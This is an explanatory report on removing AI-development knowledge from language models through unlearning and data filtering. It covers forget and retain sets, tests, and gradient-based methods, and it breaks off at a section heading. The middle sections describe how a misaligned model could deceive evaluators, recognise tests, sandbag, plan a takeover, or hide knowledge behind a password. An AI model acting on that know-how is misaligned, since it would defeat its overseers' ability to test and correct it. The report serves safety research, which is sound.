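# Removing AI-development knowledge from language models, and how easily it comes back

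## Why anyone would remove AI-development knowledge from a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove selected knowledge from a trained AI model. The idea arose from demands to delete private or copyrighted data, and safety researchers later adopted it to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and computer hacking. In principle, the same methods could target AI-development knowledge, meaning the facts, procedures and skills that people use to design, train, debug and improve models. Most experiments concern other subjects, so applying their results to AI development requires some inference.

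Knowledge is hard to remove from a large language model because of how the model learns it. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next, using billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a collection of text that may hold trillions of words. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the real text more probable. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L, where L is the prediction error on the batch and η is a small step size. Knowing some Python helps the model predict the next line of a Python tutorial, so over many steps the weights come to encode some Python. That knowledge has no particular location in the weights, and each weight takes part in many unrelated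 predictions, so a developer can't delete the knowledge like a row in a database.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure as pretraining, run on an already trained model with much less text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. It costs a small fraction as much, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it.

Many unlearning methods fine-tune a model to remove knowledge instead of adding it. The developer collects a forget set of text that represents what the model should lose, and a retain set of text that represents what it should keep. One common method uses gradient ascent on the forget set to make the model's predictions there worse, and ordinary gradient descent on the retain set to preserve everything else.

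### Three aims that share a name

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) complain in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that researchers use the word "unlearning" for goals that have little in common. They define it narrowly. Let D be the training data, F the part of it to forget, and R everything else. An unlearning procedure takes the model trained on D and returns a new one. The unlearning is exact if the new model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on R alone. They compare distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for large models, so most work in this tradition settles for an approximate version, which requires the distance between the two distributions, on some stated measure, to stay below a tolerance τ.

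That definition describes deleting the influence of particular data, which suits the legal disputes it grew out of. When someone invokes a right to be forgotten, or a publisher objects, the company has to act as though it had never held the documents. Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing the facts in them. If the same facts also appear in documents that remain in R, a retrained model will learn them anyway, and a correctly unlearned model should retain them.

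Unlearning a dataset, as Yoon and colleagues define it, also means removing any general ability the model gained from it, however useful. They imagine a developer who trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning that another company's model produced, and who then has to unlearn it. If the model refuses the original problems but is still better at new ones, it has not unlearned anything by this definition.

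Stopping certain outputs is a different goal. Yoon and colleagues sort the usual techniques by what they do:

- lowering the probability of particular answers
- scrambling the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) on particular subjects
- overwriting facts with replacements
- training the model to decline
- putting filters around it that leave the weights untouched

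They also classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, because it tests whether a model's accuracy on its questions falls and doesn't specify training documents to delete. Much of the safety literature relies on this multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber knowledge.

The remaining aim is to remove the knowledge from the weights, whichever documents it came from. Yoon and colleagues don't treat this as a separate category, but it matters most for AI development. Someone who worries about AI systems building stronger AI systems does not care whether a model learned to stabilise a training run from one paper or from a thousand forum posts. A developer could delete the influence of a whole archive of papers, and the model could still be a competent engineer because of what it learned from textbooks and public code. A developer could also train the model to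 decline every question about neural networks without removing what it knows about them.

Safety researchers mostly still use "unlearning" for any change to a trained model that is meant to remove selected knowledge and keep the rest. Yoon and colleagues accept this broad usage if people add qualifiers and test for what they claim.

### Limiting AI's part in building AI

One reason to remove this knowledge is to limit how much AI systems contribute to their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed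 most of the acceleration to AI. In a securities filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. So at least one laboratory already treats some AI-development knowledge as hazardous to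 share with outsiders.

Current proposals and commitments restrict how models are used. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help improve future ones, and that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days.

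A waiting period works as long as people keep to it. Removal is attractive because a model without AI-development knowledge would be a poor research assistant whoever ran it. But a company that removes the knowledge from its own model still has the weights and the text containing that knowledge, and can fine-tune it back in at any time. Removal therefore looks more useful for models that leave the developer's hands, or that the developer wants to keep from doing AI research unsupervised, than as a way for a laboratory to restrain itself.

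### Keeping a model ignorant of its own oversight

The other reason is that the model itself may be the adversary. Suppose training produces a misaligned model, one with goals its developers never intended, and it behaves well only because training rewards good behaviour. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the observation that a model needs a lot of information to keep up this pretence. It has to know that it is an AI in training, how gradient descent works, probably something about its own architecture, that it will later be deployed with looser constraints, and what its overseers are looking for.

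Deceiving evaluators requires even more knowledge. The model has to know that its goals differ from theirs and that they would probably shut it down if they found out. It has to recognise that it is almost certainly being tested, and know what nice behaviour would look like and how to tell when real deployment has begun. If the evaluators inspect its internal activations, it also needs a rough idea of how that works.

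The author thinks a model could piece most of this together from documents on the internet, but almost certainly not from scratch. The remedy is to leave those documents out of the training data. A crude version would drop LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, along with the machine-learning section of arXiv, where researchers post their papers. The author guesses that this would catch about 80% of the material, but no measurement supports that figure. One laboratory could filter its data this way alone, or several could agree to do it. The method is filtering rather than unlearning, since the model never learns the material, but the reasons for wanting the model ignorant still apply.

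The proposal would remove machine-learning papers because they describe what a model is and how training shapes it. The loss of AI-development knowledge is almost incidental. The model would also become a worse machine-learning engineer, which the author sees as a drawback.

The post addresses four objections. One is that some plans for making AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and a model that has never read any would be little help. The post proposes filtering first, screening the resulting model with whatever tools exist, and only then fine-tuning a specialised helper on the missing literature under close watch. Some material, such as the exact protocols for testing models, should stay hidden even from the helpers. This order is sensible, but if a modest amount of fine-tuning can teach a model alignment research, someone with worse motives could presumably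 use the same method to restore the filtered knowledge.

Removing this knowledge might also reduce a model's general ability. Training on code seems to improve reasoning, and training on machine-learning papers might do something similar. The author would be surprised if this held for the forum posts, which are a tiny share of the data, but is noticeably less sure about the papers. The author advises accepting any loss in ability. If the loss is too large, developers might use existing models to write plausible but subtly wrong alignment texts and train on those. Yoon and colleagues raise the same worry about their reasoning traces, that when a model has learned a general skill from a body of text, removing what the text taught also removes some of the skill.

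The author is most dismissive of the objection that good training data is running out, pointing out that developers already discard pornographic and copyrighted text, where much less is at stake for safety.

The last objection is that a filter will miss things and a very capable model will infer what was removed. The author grants that this may be true, but replies that nobody knows yet and that filtering has little downside and a large possible gain. If Anyone Builds It's *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers* (2025), from the companion website to a book on extinction risk from AI, states the objection more bluntly: an AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once it is dead.

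The objection seems right for ideas as general as those, but it is much weaker for specific facts. A model can't deduce which tests a company runs, or what score sets off an alarm, without evidence. A commenter under the 2023 post called removing entire sites too crude and suggested having a language model search the data for narrow topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. The author agreed that the filter could be much more targeted.

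### Roger's case for removal from the weights

Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) makes a related argument about models that have already learned the material. He wrote it alongside a paper with Aghyad Deeb that tested existing unlearning methods. Roger and Deeb fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and found that other, independent facts largely returned. Roger concluded that the methods of the time were more like training a model to refuse than removing information, but he did not think removal was impossible, and he described how it could be useful.

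Roger is concerned about takeover by a misaligned AI at roughly the stage when such systems first become very dangerous and very useful. A model that knows no biology cannot easily threaten anyone with a pathogen. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities a model "knows" are fabricated, it runs a high risk of getting caught when it tries one. Planning a takeover is harder for a model that has never read a description of one and does not know who runs the laboratory or which of its thoughts its overseers can read. He also likes the approach because developers can check it fairly easily, which he does not think is true of other ways to limit the knowledge an AI can access.

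He sorts the candidates for removal by how hard they would be for a model to work out again. Biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation are very hard to reconstruct. A model that thinks long enough could probably work out strategies by which a misaligned AI could gain power, known classes of software vulnerability, persuasion techniques and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). He would still remove these, as long as the developer does at least basic monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Presumably this is because a model can use a memorised plan without writing anything down, whereas working one out takes many steps that a monitor can read. Models that defend against these threats would keep the knowledge.

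Roger's list includes biology, situational facts and takeover strategy, but not machine learning. The list ends with an ellipsis, so the omission may not be deliberate. Still, extending his argument to AI development requires steps he did not provide.

He believes developers could remove skills as well as facts, because a skill such as writing Python depends on information, like the syntax, that they could in principle take out. This matters because AI development is largely skill. A commenter doubted that skills and facts would behave alike, citing interpretability research that suggests models store arbitrary facts in different circuitry from learned skills.

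Other parts of the post weaken the case for removing AI-development knowledge. Roger says removal cannot address two kinds of ability. The first is using permitted knowledge for a forbidden end. For example, a model that can help students with hacking exercises can also help criminals. Much of AI development seems close to this case, since it is ordinary programming and mathematics put to a particular use. The second is knowledge that the model rediscovers or that someone supplies in the prompt, and Roger expects this category to grow as models improve. He does not claim that removal would restrain a radically superintelligent system.

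### Who might get it back

Whether someone can recover removed knowledge depends on their access to the model. A user with chat access can only send text, such as a jailbreak or a textbook chapter for the model to work from. Controlling the model's outputs may be enough against such a user, and Yoon and colleagues accept that it often is when exposure to users is the only risk. Developers can also monitor and close accounts, although, as a commenter on Roger's post points out, they can almost never tell whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker.

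Someone who holds the weights, either because the developer published them or because they were stolen, has many more options. They can switch off any filter, alter the model's activations while it runs, and fine-tune it. No method can stop them from teaching the model machine learning from textbooks, so the fair comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge. The removal was real if relearning takes about as much text and computation as learning the first time, but if a few examples bring everything back, the model still had the knowledge.

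The model itself may be able to use whatever knowledge remains in its weights during another task, without a jailbreak or a training run, while deliberately answering test questions on the subject wrongly. Evaluators call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and Roger expects his test to be relatively robust to it. Fine-tuning on some of the facts pushes the model to answer, so a model that was holding back should start getting the others right as well.

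A commenter wondered whether the test was too strict, since a model might fail it even after every trace of Harry Potter had been removed. The removal might leave a gap so distinctive that a little fine-tuning on the books would let the model fill in the rest. The reply was that such a gap would hardly be reassuring. If a developer had replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, an attacker or a misaligned model could notice the pattern and reverse the answers.

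Another comment in the same discussion describes a worse possibility, in which someone makes a model that resists fine-tuning and outputs the hazardous material only when the prompt contains a certain password. People without the password could not extract the knowledge even if they had the weights, and Roger's test would wrongly indicate that it was gone.

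## What would have to be removed

Before anyone can check whether a model has lost its AI-development knowledge, someone has to define that knowledge. This is harder than defining the contents of a novel, which has a clear beginning and end, because AI development overlaps with statistics and ordinary programming, and much of what its practitioners know has never been published.

### The parts of the subject

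Published facts look like the easiest part to remove. They cover architectures (the designs that determine how a model's numbers feed into one another), optimisers (the algorithms that use prediction errors to adjust the weights) and scaling results (how a model's error after training depends on its size and the amount of training text). Papers state these facts outright, so a developer can collect the papers and write exam questions about the facts in them.

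Unpublished engineering practice is harder to identify. Laboratories learn which settings remain reliable on thousands of processors, which mixtures of training text work and which promising techniques fail, and they keep much of this private, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. A model trained only on public text contains little of this knowledge to remove. There is much more to remove from a model that a laboratory has trained on its own code and internal documents, which is also the model most likely to help build its successor.

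AI development also involves procedures, such as debugging a training run, comparing two methods fairly, or finding out why a result won't replicate. Textbooks describe some of these, but models probably also learn them from code and from the programming tasks developers now train them on after pretraining. Unlearning based on a forget set of documents might not remove what a model learned by practising.

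Papers contain traces of research judgement, meaning a sense of which idea to try and when to drop it. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that propose research projects. Its developers made the training examples from 14,500 machine-learning papers, removing every measured result and leaving the problem, the proposed method and the limitations. The examples therefore show which directions researchers thought worth pursuing. If a model can learn judgement from them, a model trained on the original papers may already have learned some.

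AI development depends on linear algebra, calculus, probability and programming. Nobody wants to remove these, since a model without them would be useless for most technical work.

### A training run that goes wrong

Suppose a company has been training a language model on a few thousand processors for three weeks. The loss, which measures prediction error, has been falling smoothly, but then jumps within minutes. An engineer pastes the logs into an AI assistant and asks why the loss jumped.

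Before suggesting a remedy, a good assistant would compare the jump with the loss curve's normal variation, look for anything that changed just beforehand, and check whether the trouble began on one processor or on all of them at once. It would then check whether the gradients (the computed corrections to the weights) grew before the loss did. The table lists what the assistant needs to know to do this, and whether people in three other fields need the same knowledge. Scientific computing here means large simulations of things like weather or fluids.

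| What the assistant must know | Statistics | Software engineering | Scientific computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much an error measure varies from one batch of data to the next | yes | no | yes |
| How to find what changed in the code or settings before the jump | no | yes | yes |
| How corrupted or duplicated data shows up in the results | yes | yes | yes |
| How processors exchange partial results, and how one faulty machine spoils the total | no | yes | yes |
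| How rounding and overflow behave when each number has only 16 bits | no | sometimes | yes |
| Why too large a step makes gradient descent overshoot | yes | no | yes |
| How the running averages inside Adam, a widely used optimiser, can lag behind the gradients and produce an oversized step | rarely | no | rarely |
| Which parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, tend to become unstable | no | no | no |
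| When to return to a saved copy and skip some data, and when to lower the step size instead | no | no | partly |
| Whether a jump of this shape usually heals by itself | no | no | no |

Specialists could dispute individual entries, but broadly, scientific computing needs the first six items outright, and the last four belong mostly to people who train neural networks. Removing only those four would leave a model with roughly the knowledge of a capable engineer from a weather centre. It could still narrow down the cause, and it would probably suggest restarting from the last saved copy, because long simulations crash too. But it would rely more on guesswork and waste more computing time. If all ten were removed, the model could no longer debug the weather simulation.

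### How biology and hacking differ

AI development differs from the hazardous subjects in WMDP in ways that mostly make removal harder.

Biology also has an enormous literature, but WMDP's forget sets needed only the hazardous part of it. WMDP set out a threat model, chose subfields and filtered specialist databases. AI development has no comparable hazardous part, because a paper on a better optimiser is both mainstream research and what a developer would want the model to forget. The literature also keeps growing. *IdeaScientist*, published in October 2026, started from 104,000 candidate machine-learning papers dated since 1 January, more than ten thousand a month.

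Keyword searches give only a rough estimate of how much text is involved. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a project that filtered biological-threat material, the keyword stage sent about 10% of documents to a more careful classifier and approved the rest. These similar shares are weak evidence of the relative size of the two subjects. The AI filter looked for discussion of AI systems, so it would catch a film review about a robot and might miss a page of training code.

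Knowledge of AI development overlaps more with permitted uses than knowledge of virology does. Few customers have an innocent reason to make a pathogen more transmissible, but training a model is ordinary work for an analyst at a bank or a hospital. Cybersecurity is the closest comparison, since defenders study the same flaws as attackers, and it gives some idea of the likely damage to permitted uses. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to unlearn hacking knowledge, using a method called Representation Rerouting and a forget set written by another model. Its accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions fell from 41.5% to 23.9%, about what guessing would give. Its performance on school mathematics barely dropped, but its accuracy on the computer-security questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from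 66.0% to 33.7%.

That damage was avoidable. RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on forget-set text, lowered Mistral's WMDP score just as far with the same forget set, but left it at 64.7% on computer security. The same method and forget set left Llama 3 at only 29.3% on those questions. So a developer can't assume that a method that spares the neighbouring subject in one model will spare it in another.

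WMDP can also be divided into questions about facts and questions about skills. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger explains that he and Deeb dropped the skill-based questions, along with questions that covered the same facts as others, when they built their test of whether unlearned facts return. A test of AI development could likewise cover only facts, but the training-run example suggests that this would leave out much of what matters.

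The last difference is how easily a model can check an answer. Testing an idea about a virus takes a laboratory and perhaps months, but someone can often test an idea about an optimiser within an hour by training a tiny model. Hacking is also quick to check, since an exploit either works on a test machine or doesn't. Quick checking helps a model that has lost some knowledge, because it can try several guesses and keep the one that works. However, some problems appear only in very large runs, which are too expensive to repeat just to test a guess.

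### Harmless pieces that combine

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) argues that unlearning cannot fully control what a model can do. It distinguishes knowledge, often a localised fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. No single document teaches a capability, and developers want to keep the pieces because they are useful and mostly harmless. A model that has unlearned a security exploit may therefore rebuild it from basic programming concepts.

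They rank knowledge and abilities by how hard they are to remove. The effect of particular documents is relatively simple to remove, and general knowledge spread over many documents is harder. Knowledge whose danger depends on who uses it and for what is harder still, followed by abilities that a model has built from several basic skills. A fact about one architecture is therefore among the easier things to remove, and the ability to diagnose a failing training run is among the hardest.

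Barez and colleagues also warn that removing dangerous knowledge can leave a model unable to recognise danger. Their example is a model that has forgotten how security vulnerabilities work and so fails to notice or avoid them. Similarly, AI developers might want one model to watch another for unauthorised changes to training code, and a model that knows nothing about training could not do this.

This is an argument with illustrations, not an experimental result. The cited evidence of knowledge returning after unlearning comes mostly from fine-tuning and adversarial prompts, neither of which shows a model piecing the knowledge together by reasoning. Still, the argument is hard to reject, because deleting a fact achieves little if the model can reason and retains two other facts that together imply it.

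The natural response is to delete one of the first two as well. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) turns this into a procedure that maps the chains of reasoning by which a model could recover a fact, weights them by how confident the model is in each piece, and computes a minimum cut, the lowest-weight set of links whose removal breaks every chain. The paper reports that this produces substantially deeper forgetting than methods that target facts in isolation, while preserving the model's general usefulness.

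Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of how much memory it takes to train a network with 7 billion weights. In a common set-up, each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2, and the Adam optimizer needs 12 more for a precise copy of the weight and two running averages. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes before counting activations. If the developer removes only the 112 figure, the model can still calculate it from the other numbers. The developer could leave multiplication intact and instead remove knowledge of what Adam stores, which hardly anyone needs outside machine learning.

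Much specialist knowledge is harder to recover because nobody can deduce it. For example, finding out which part of a transformer becomes unstable at a given size requires experiments. Even where deduction is possible, it introduces errors. If a job depends on twenty missing facts and the model deduces each one correctly 90% of the time, it gets all twenty right only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20, assuming the errors are independent).

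The reply is correct that combining harmless pieces takes work, but it is weaker for AI development than for biology because experiments in AI development are cheap. A model that can test each of its twenty guesses before moving on doesn't have to get them all right the first time. The minimum cut also gets larger as the number of routes grows. A memory calculation has perhaps one or two routes, while an engineer can tackle a failing training run in many ways, most of which rely on general knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Removing the whole skill cleanly looks infeasible. Making the model slower and less reliable at it seems possible, but only an experiment could show by how much.

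### Writing the forget set and the retain set

A developer who wanted to run that experiment would first need a forget set, and a language model could write much of it. The pipeline of Zhu and colleagues takes only the name of a subject as input. GPT-4o-mini divides the subject into 10 subdomains and writes 20 bullet points for each subdomain at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then turns each bullet point into five textbook-style chapters, and the 20,000 longest sentences from the resulting 4,000 chapters become the forget set.

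Machine-written sets often worked about as well as the sets that WMDP's experts had assembled. With RMU on Mistral, both sets lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 67.5% to 30.9%. On Llama 3 the expert set worked much better, lowering accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the machine-written set lowered it only to 49.2%. For the Harry Potter novels, machine-written text consistently worked better than excerpts from the books, so using the original documents is not always the best approach.

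Zhu and colleagues also tried a cybersecurity forget set that other researchers had built by scraping relevant websites and filtering the text by length or keywords. Unlearning it with RMU cut Mistral's score on school mathematics problems from 50.2% to 4.5%. They take this as evidence that unlearning is very sensitive to the choice of forget set. The most likely explanation is that the scraped text contained a lot of ordinary reasoning and code, which the model unlearned along with the hacking knowledge. Machine-learning papers are also full of ordinary reasoning and code, so a forget set made by downloading them could easily cause the same damage.

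Machine-written text has its own problem here, because a chapter on neural networks for high-school pupils would mostly explain slopes, averages and matrices. It would make sense to drop the lower educational levels and write about the items near the bottom of the training-run table one at a time. The text would also have to include code, logs and accounts of debugging, since the aim is to remove procedures as well as facts. A model can't describe unpublished practices it has never seen, so a laboratory would have to supply its own internal documents for those.

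If the developer selects existing documents instead, labeling each document as a whole may be too coarse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn capabilities from short stretches inside longer documents. Removing whole documents to catch those stretches throws away a lot of harmless text. A climate paper, for example, might have one page on training a neural network and thirty on the ocean, and only the one page belongs in the forget set. The researchers therefore label individual tokens (words or pieces of words), and they aim to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. That boundary resembles the one between machine learning and statistics.

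Some authors already mark their posts with a canary string, a fixed sequence of characters that lets developers find a page and leave it out of the training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* points out that this depends on each author choosing to add the string, and that few people know about it.

The retain set needs as much care as the forget set. Zhu and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia, which does little to preserve knowledge of subjects close to the target. For AI development, the retain set would need statistics textbooks, simulation code, material on distributed systems and plenty of everyday Python. The developer would also have to decide, because no algorithm can, whether the model should still help a hospital analyst fit a small neural network.

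A run can get a better overall score while doing more damage to subjects the model should retain. Zhu and colleagues rank their runs by U = −0.5 S_f + 0.5 S_r, where S_f is the percentage change in accuracy on the forgotten subject and S_r is the average percentage change on general tests. In one run on Llama 3, which used a biology forget set filtered from existing text, general performance fell by 16.6% and accuracy on college biology dropped from 74.3% to 29.4%. That run still scored 22.9, while the run with a machine-written set scored 21.4 and kept college biology accuracy at 73.4%. Experiments on removing AI-development knowledge should therefore report accuracy on neighbouring subjects separately.

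### What a test would have to measure

Unlearning research on programming offers a better pattern for the test. A software library gives programmers a set of named commands, called its application programming interface (API), and its maintainers sometimes retire old commands in favour of new ones. Models that learned from old code keep suggesting the retired commands. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this habit from three small code models. They started from 145 retired commands and their replacements in eight Python libraries, including the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow.

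To check that a model actually had the habit of using a retired command, the researchers took five completions from the original model for each piece of unfinished code and kept the example only if the command appeared. This left more than 7,000 examples across the three models. They then checked that the command had also disappeared in new contexts where the original model would have used it. To see what else had changed, they used a much larger collection of unrelated code, with 15,215 examples for one of the models.

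Someone testing the removal of AI-development knowledge could use the same design. The forget items would be tasks that the original model can do, such as finding the fault in a broken training run. The new contexts would contain the same fault in a different library or under a different description. Matched pairs would work well for the unrelated collection, with the same kind of machine failure affecting a training run in one version and an ocean simulation in the other. A successful method would lower the model's score on the training-run version without changing its score on the ocean-simulation version.

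Liu and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods and found that gradient difference (ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set) best balanced suppressing the retired commands with preserving the rest of the model's code. Several other methods suppressed the commands strongly but did more damage to the rest of the code. Commands that the maintainers retired after the model's training data ended were considerably harder to remove than those retired earlier, perhaps because the model had only seen them as current. If so, up-to-date AI-development knowledge may be harder to remove than obsolete knowledge.

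Liu and colleagues' standard for success is very different from the one needed here. In one of their examples, a program has to check whether an object is close to its goal, and the model can do this with a retired distance command, its replacement or several other commands. They accept any alternative to the retired command, and they designed their test so that the alternatives survive. An attempt to stop a model from doing AI research fails if the model can still get the same result another way.

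Multiple-choice questions can't detect such routes. In MMLU's machine-learning subject, a model has to recognise the correct statement among four, while in research it has to choose an experiment, write it, run it, notice that something is off and try again. A model might score badly and still improve an optimiser by trial and error, or score well from memorised definitions and be unable to handle a real training run. A lower MMLU score after unlearning therefore can't show that the skill has gone, though the score is worth reporting as a check on textbook facts.

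Deeb and Roger's held-out fact test works only if fine-tuning on one group of facts doesn't help the model with the other. Facts about AI development are related, so a model that relearned how one optimiser works could guess how a similar one does, and the tester would mistake new learning for recovered memory. Inventing a fictional technique, teaching it to the model and then removing it would avoid the overlap, but may make unlearning look more effective than it is on real knowledge. In a later correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger reports that once he and Deeb had repaired a faulty dataset of invented birthdays, unlearning did seem to remove them, though it still failed on facts that models had learned in pretraining. He acknowledges that this is only one dataset.

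Tests of actual research work do exist. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, list several:

- MLE-Bench, with 75 tasks in the style of online data-science competitions
- AIRSBench, with 20 tasks
- MLGym-Bench and MLAgentBench, with 13 each
- RE-Bench, with 7

They find faults in these tests that matter even more for unlearning. Many of the tests require an agent to write a whole codebase, so the score partly measures software engineering, and a drop after unlearning might mean the model had become a worse programmer in general. Others start from complete working code, and agents tend to adjust the settings instead of inventing anything. Public solutions to some tasks are probably in the training data, so unlearning might lower the score by erasing a memorised solution without reducing the model's research skill.

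Goldie and colleagues built DiscoGen, a task generator that avoids some of this. Each task fixes most of the code and leaves a few modules open, such as the loss function and the network design. The agent develops its algorithm on some datasets, and only after it has finished does DiscoGen set up the others and measure the algorithm on them. For a research area with m modules, d datasets and b software variants, the number of possible tasks is 6b(2^m − 1)(3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1). The factor of 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two kinds of starting code, the first bracket counts the choices of open modules, and the second counts the ways to divide the datasets. Three modules, four datasets and one variant give 2,100 tasks, and all the areas together give about 100 billion.

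Because the surrounding code is fixed, a low score on such a task is more likely to reflect weak knowledge of machine learning and less likely to reflect weak programming. Recording how many experiments the model ran, as well as its final score, would help because a model that has lost the knowledge may still reach the same answer after ten times as many attempts. However, DiscoGen tests whether a model can invent algorithms and would not show whether it can rescue a failing run on thousands of processors. A test of that skill would have to simulate the faults.

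### Direct evidence

Eight searches on 5 December 2026 (four of arXiv, three of the web and one of the news) found no experiment that set out to remove AI-development knowledge from a model. So few searches could have missed a published experiment, and a laboratory could have tried it internally without publishing. The 2023 proposal to leave machine-learning research out of the training data did not include an experiment.

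Some of the retired commands that Liu and colleagues studied come from PyTorch and TensorFlow, which programmers use to build models, so they are small pieces of AI-development knowledge. But every retired command has a replacement, and the researchers wanted the models to keep writing working code.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer in scale. The researchers removed all the text flagged by a keyword filter, replaced it with random samples of the remaining text, and found that all their final models performed comparably on general benchmarks. This is mild evidence that a model can reason well without reading about AI. The filter was deliberately overinclusive, and the researchers consider it unsuitable for commercial training. They were studying whether text about AI makes models behave better or worse, and general benchmarks don't measure whether removing that text makes models worse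 at building other models.

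## How unlearning methods change a model

The best guide to how unlearning methods would perform on AI-development knowledge is how they have performed on other subjects. Much of that evidence comes from tests using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the benchmark and RMU, now one of the most widely used unlearning methods.

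### The WMDP questions

WMDP contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on hacking and 408 on chemistry. The academics and technical consultants who wrote them started from threat models, which break an attack into stages, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. For hacking, the stages are gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000.

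The questions are proxies because a public exam on building weapons would help people build them. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The team dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, two more experts reviewed each question for sensitivity, and lawyers checked the whole set against US export controls.

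This screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about the same on the private and public questions, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the biology proxy works. A laboratory could run a similar check for AI development by writing private questions about its own unpublished practices and testing whether scores on them rise and fall with scores on public questions about related techniques.

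Li and colleagues caution that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker much, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan, and may have memorised sentences from the papers behind the questions. The hacking questions come closer to testing skill, since more than 40% of them ask about assembly code, program functions or captured network traffic. Perhaps for that reason, GPT-4 scored only 55.3% on hacking, compared with 82.2% on biology.

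### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest unlearning method runs training backwards. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. Ordinary training lowers the prediction error, −log π_θ(y|x). Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x).

This is meant to roughly undo the steps by which the model learned the text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* why it tends to go wrong. As a probability shrinks towards zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the loss has no lowest value at which training could settle. Cutting the probability of a sentence from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.001% to 0.0001%, even though by then the model would almost never produce the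 sentence anyway. The updates therefore stay large long after they have stopped being useful, and they start to wreck the rest of the model.

Models that unlearn by gradient ascent often end up producing gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They demonstrated it on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on all 200 authors and then tried to remove some of them. With two authors (1%) to remove, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update, and then the results deteriorated drastically.

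One problem is that most of the words in a forget set don't carry the facts to be removed. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) gives the example of nine tokens from a TOFU answer about the jobs of an author's parents. Only "florist", "game" and "developer" carry the facts, and the rest are words like "was" and "a". Gradient ascent makes all nine less likely, which helps explain why whole machine-learning papers would be a risky forget set.

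Gradient difference tries to repair this damage as it goes. It adds the ordinary prediction error on the retain set:

L_GD = L_GA + λ × (average over the retain set of −log π_θ(y|x)).

The number λ sets how much the retain set counts. This combination also collapsed in the TOFU experiments, although it protected the model better along the way. The retain term rewards the model for predicting other text well, but the forget term can still decrease without limit. A developer can stop the training early, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from task to task with no clear pattern. However, gradient difference performed best in Liu and colleagues' tests on retired programming commands, so collapse depends on the task and the tuning.

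### Negative preference optimisation

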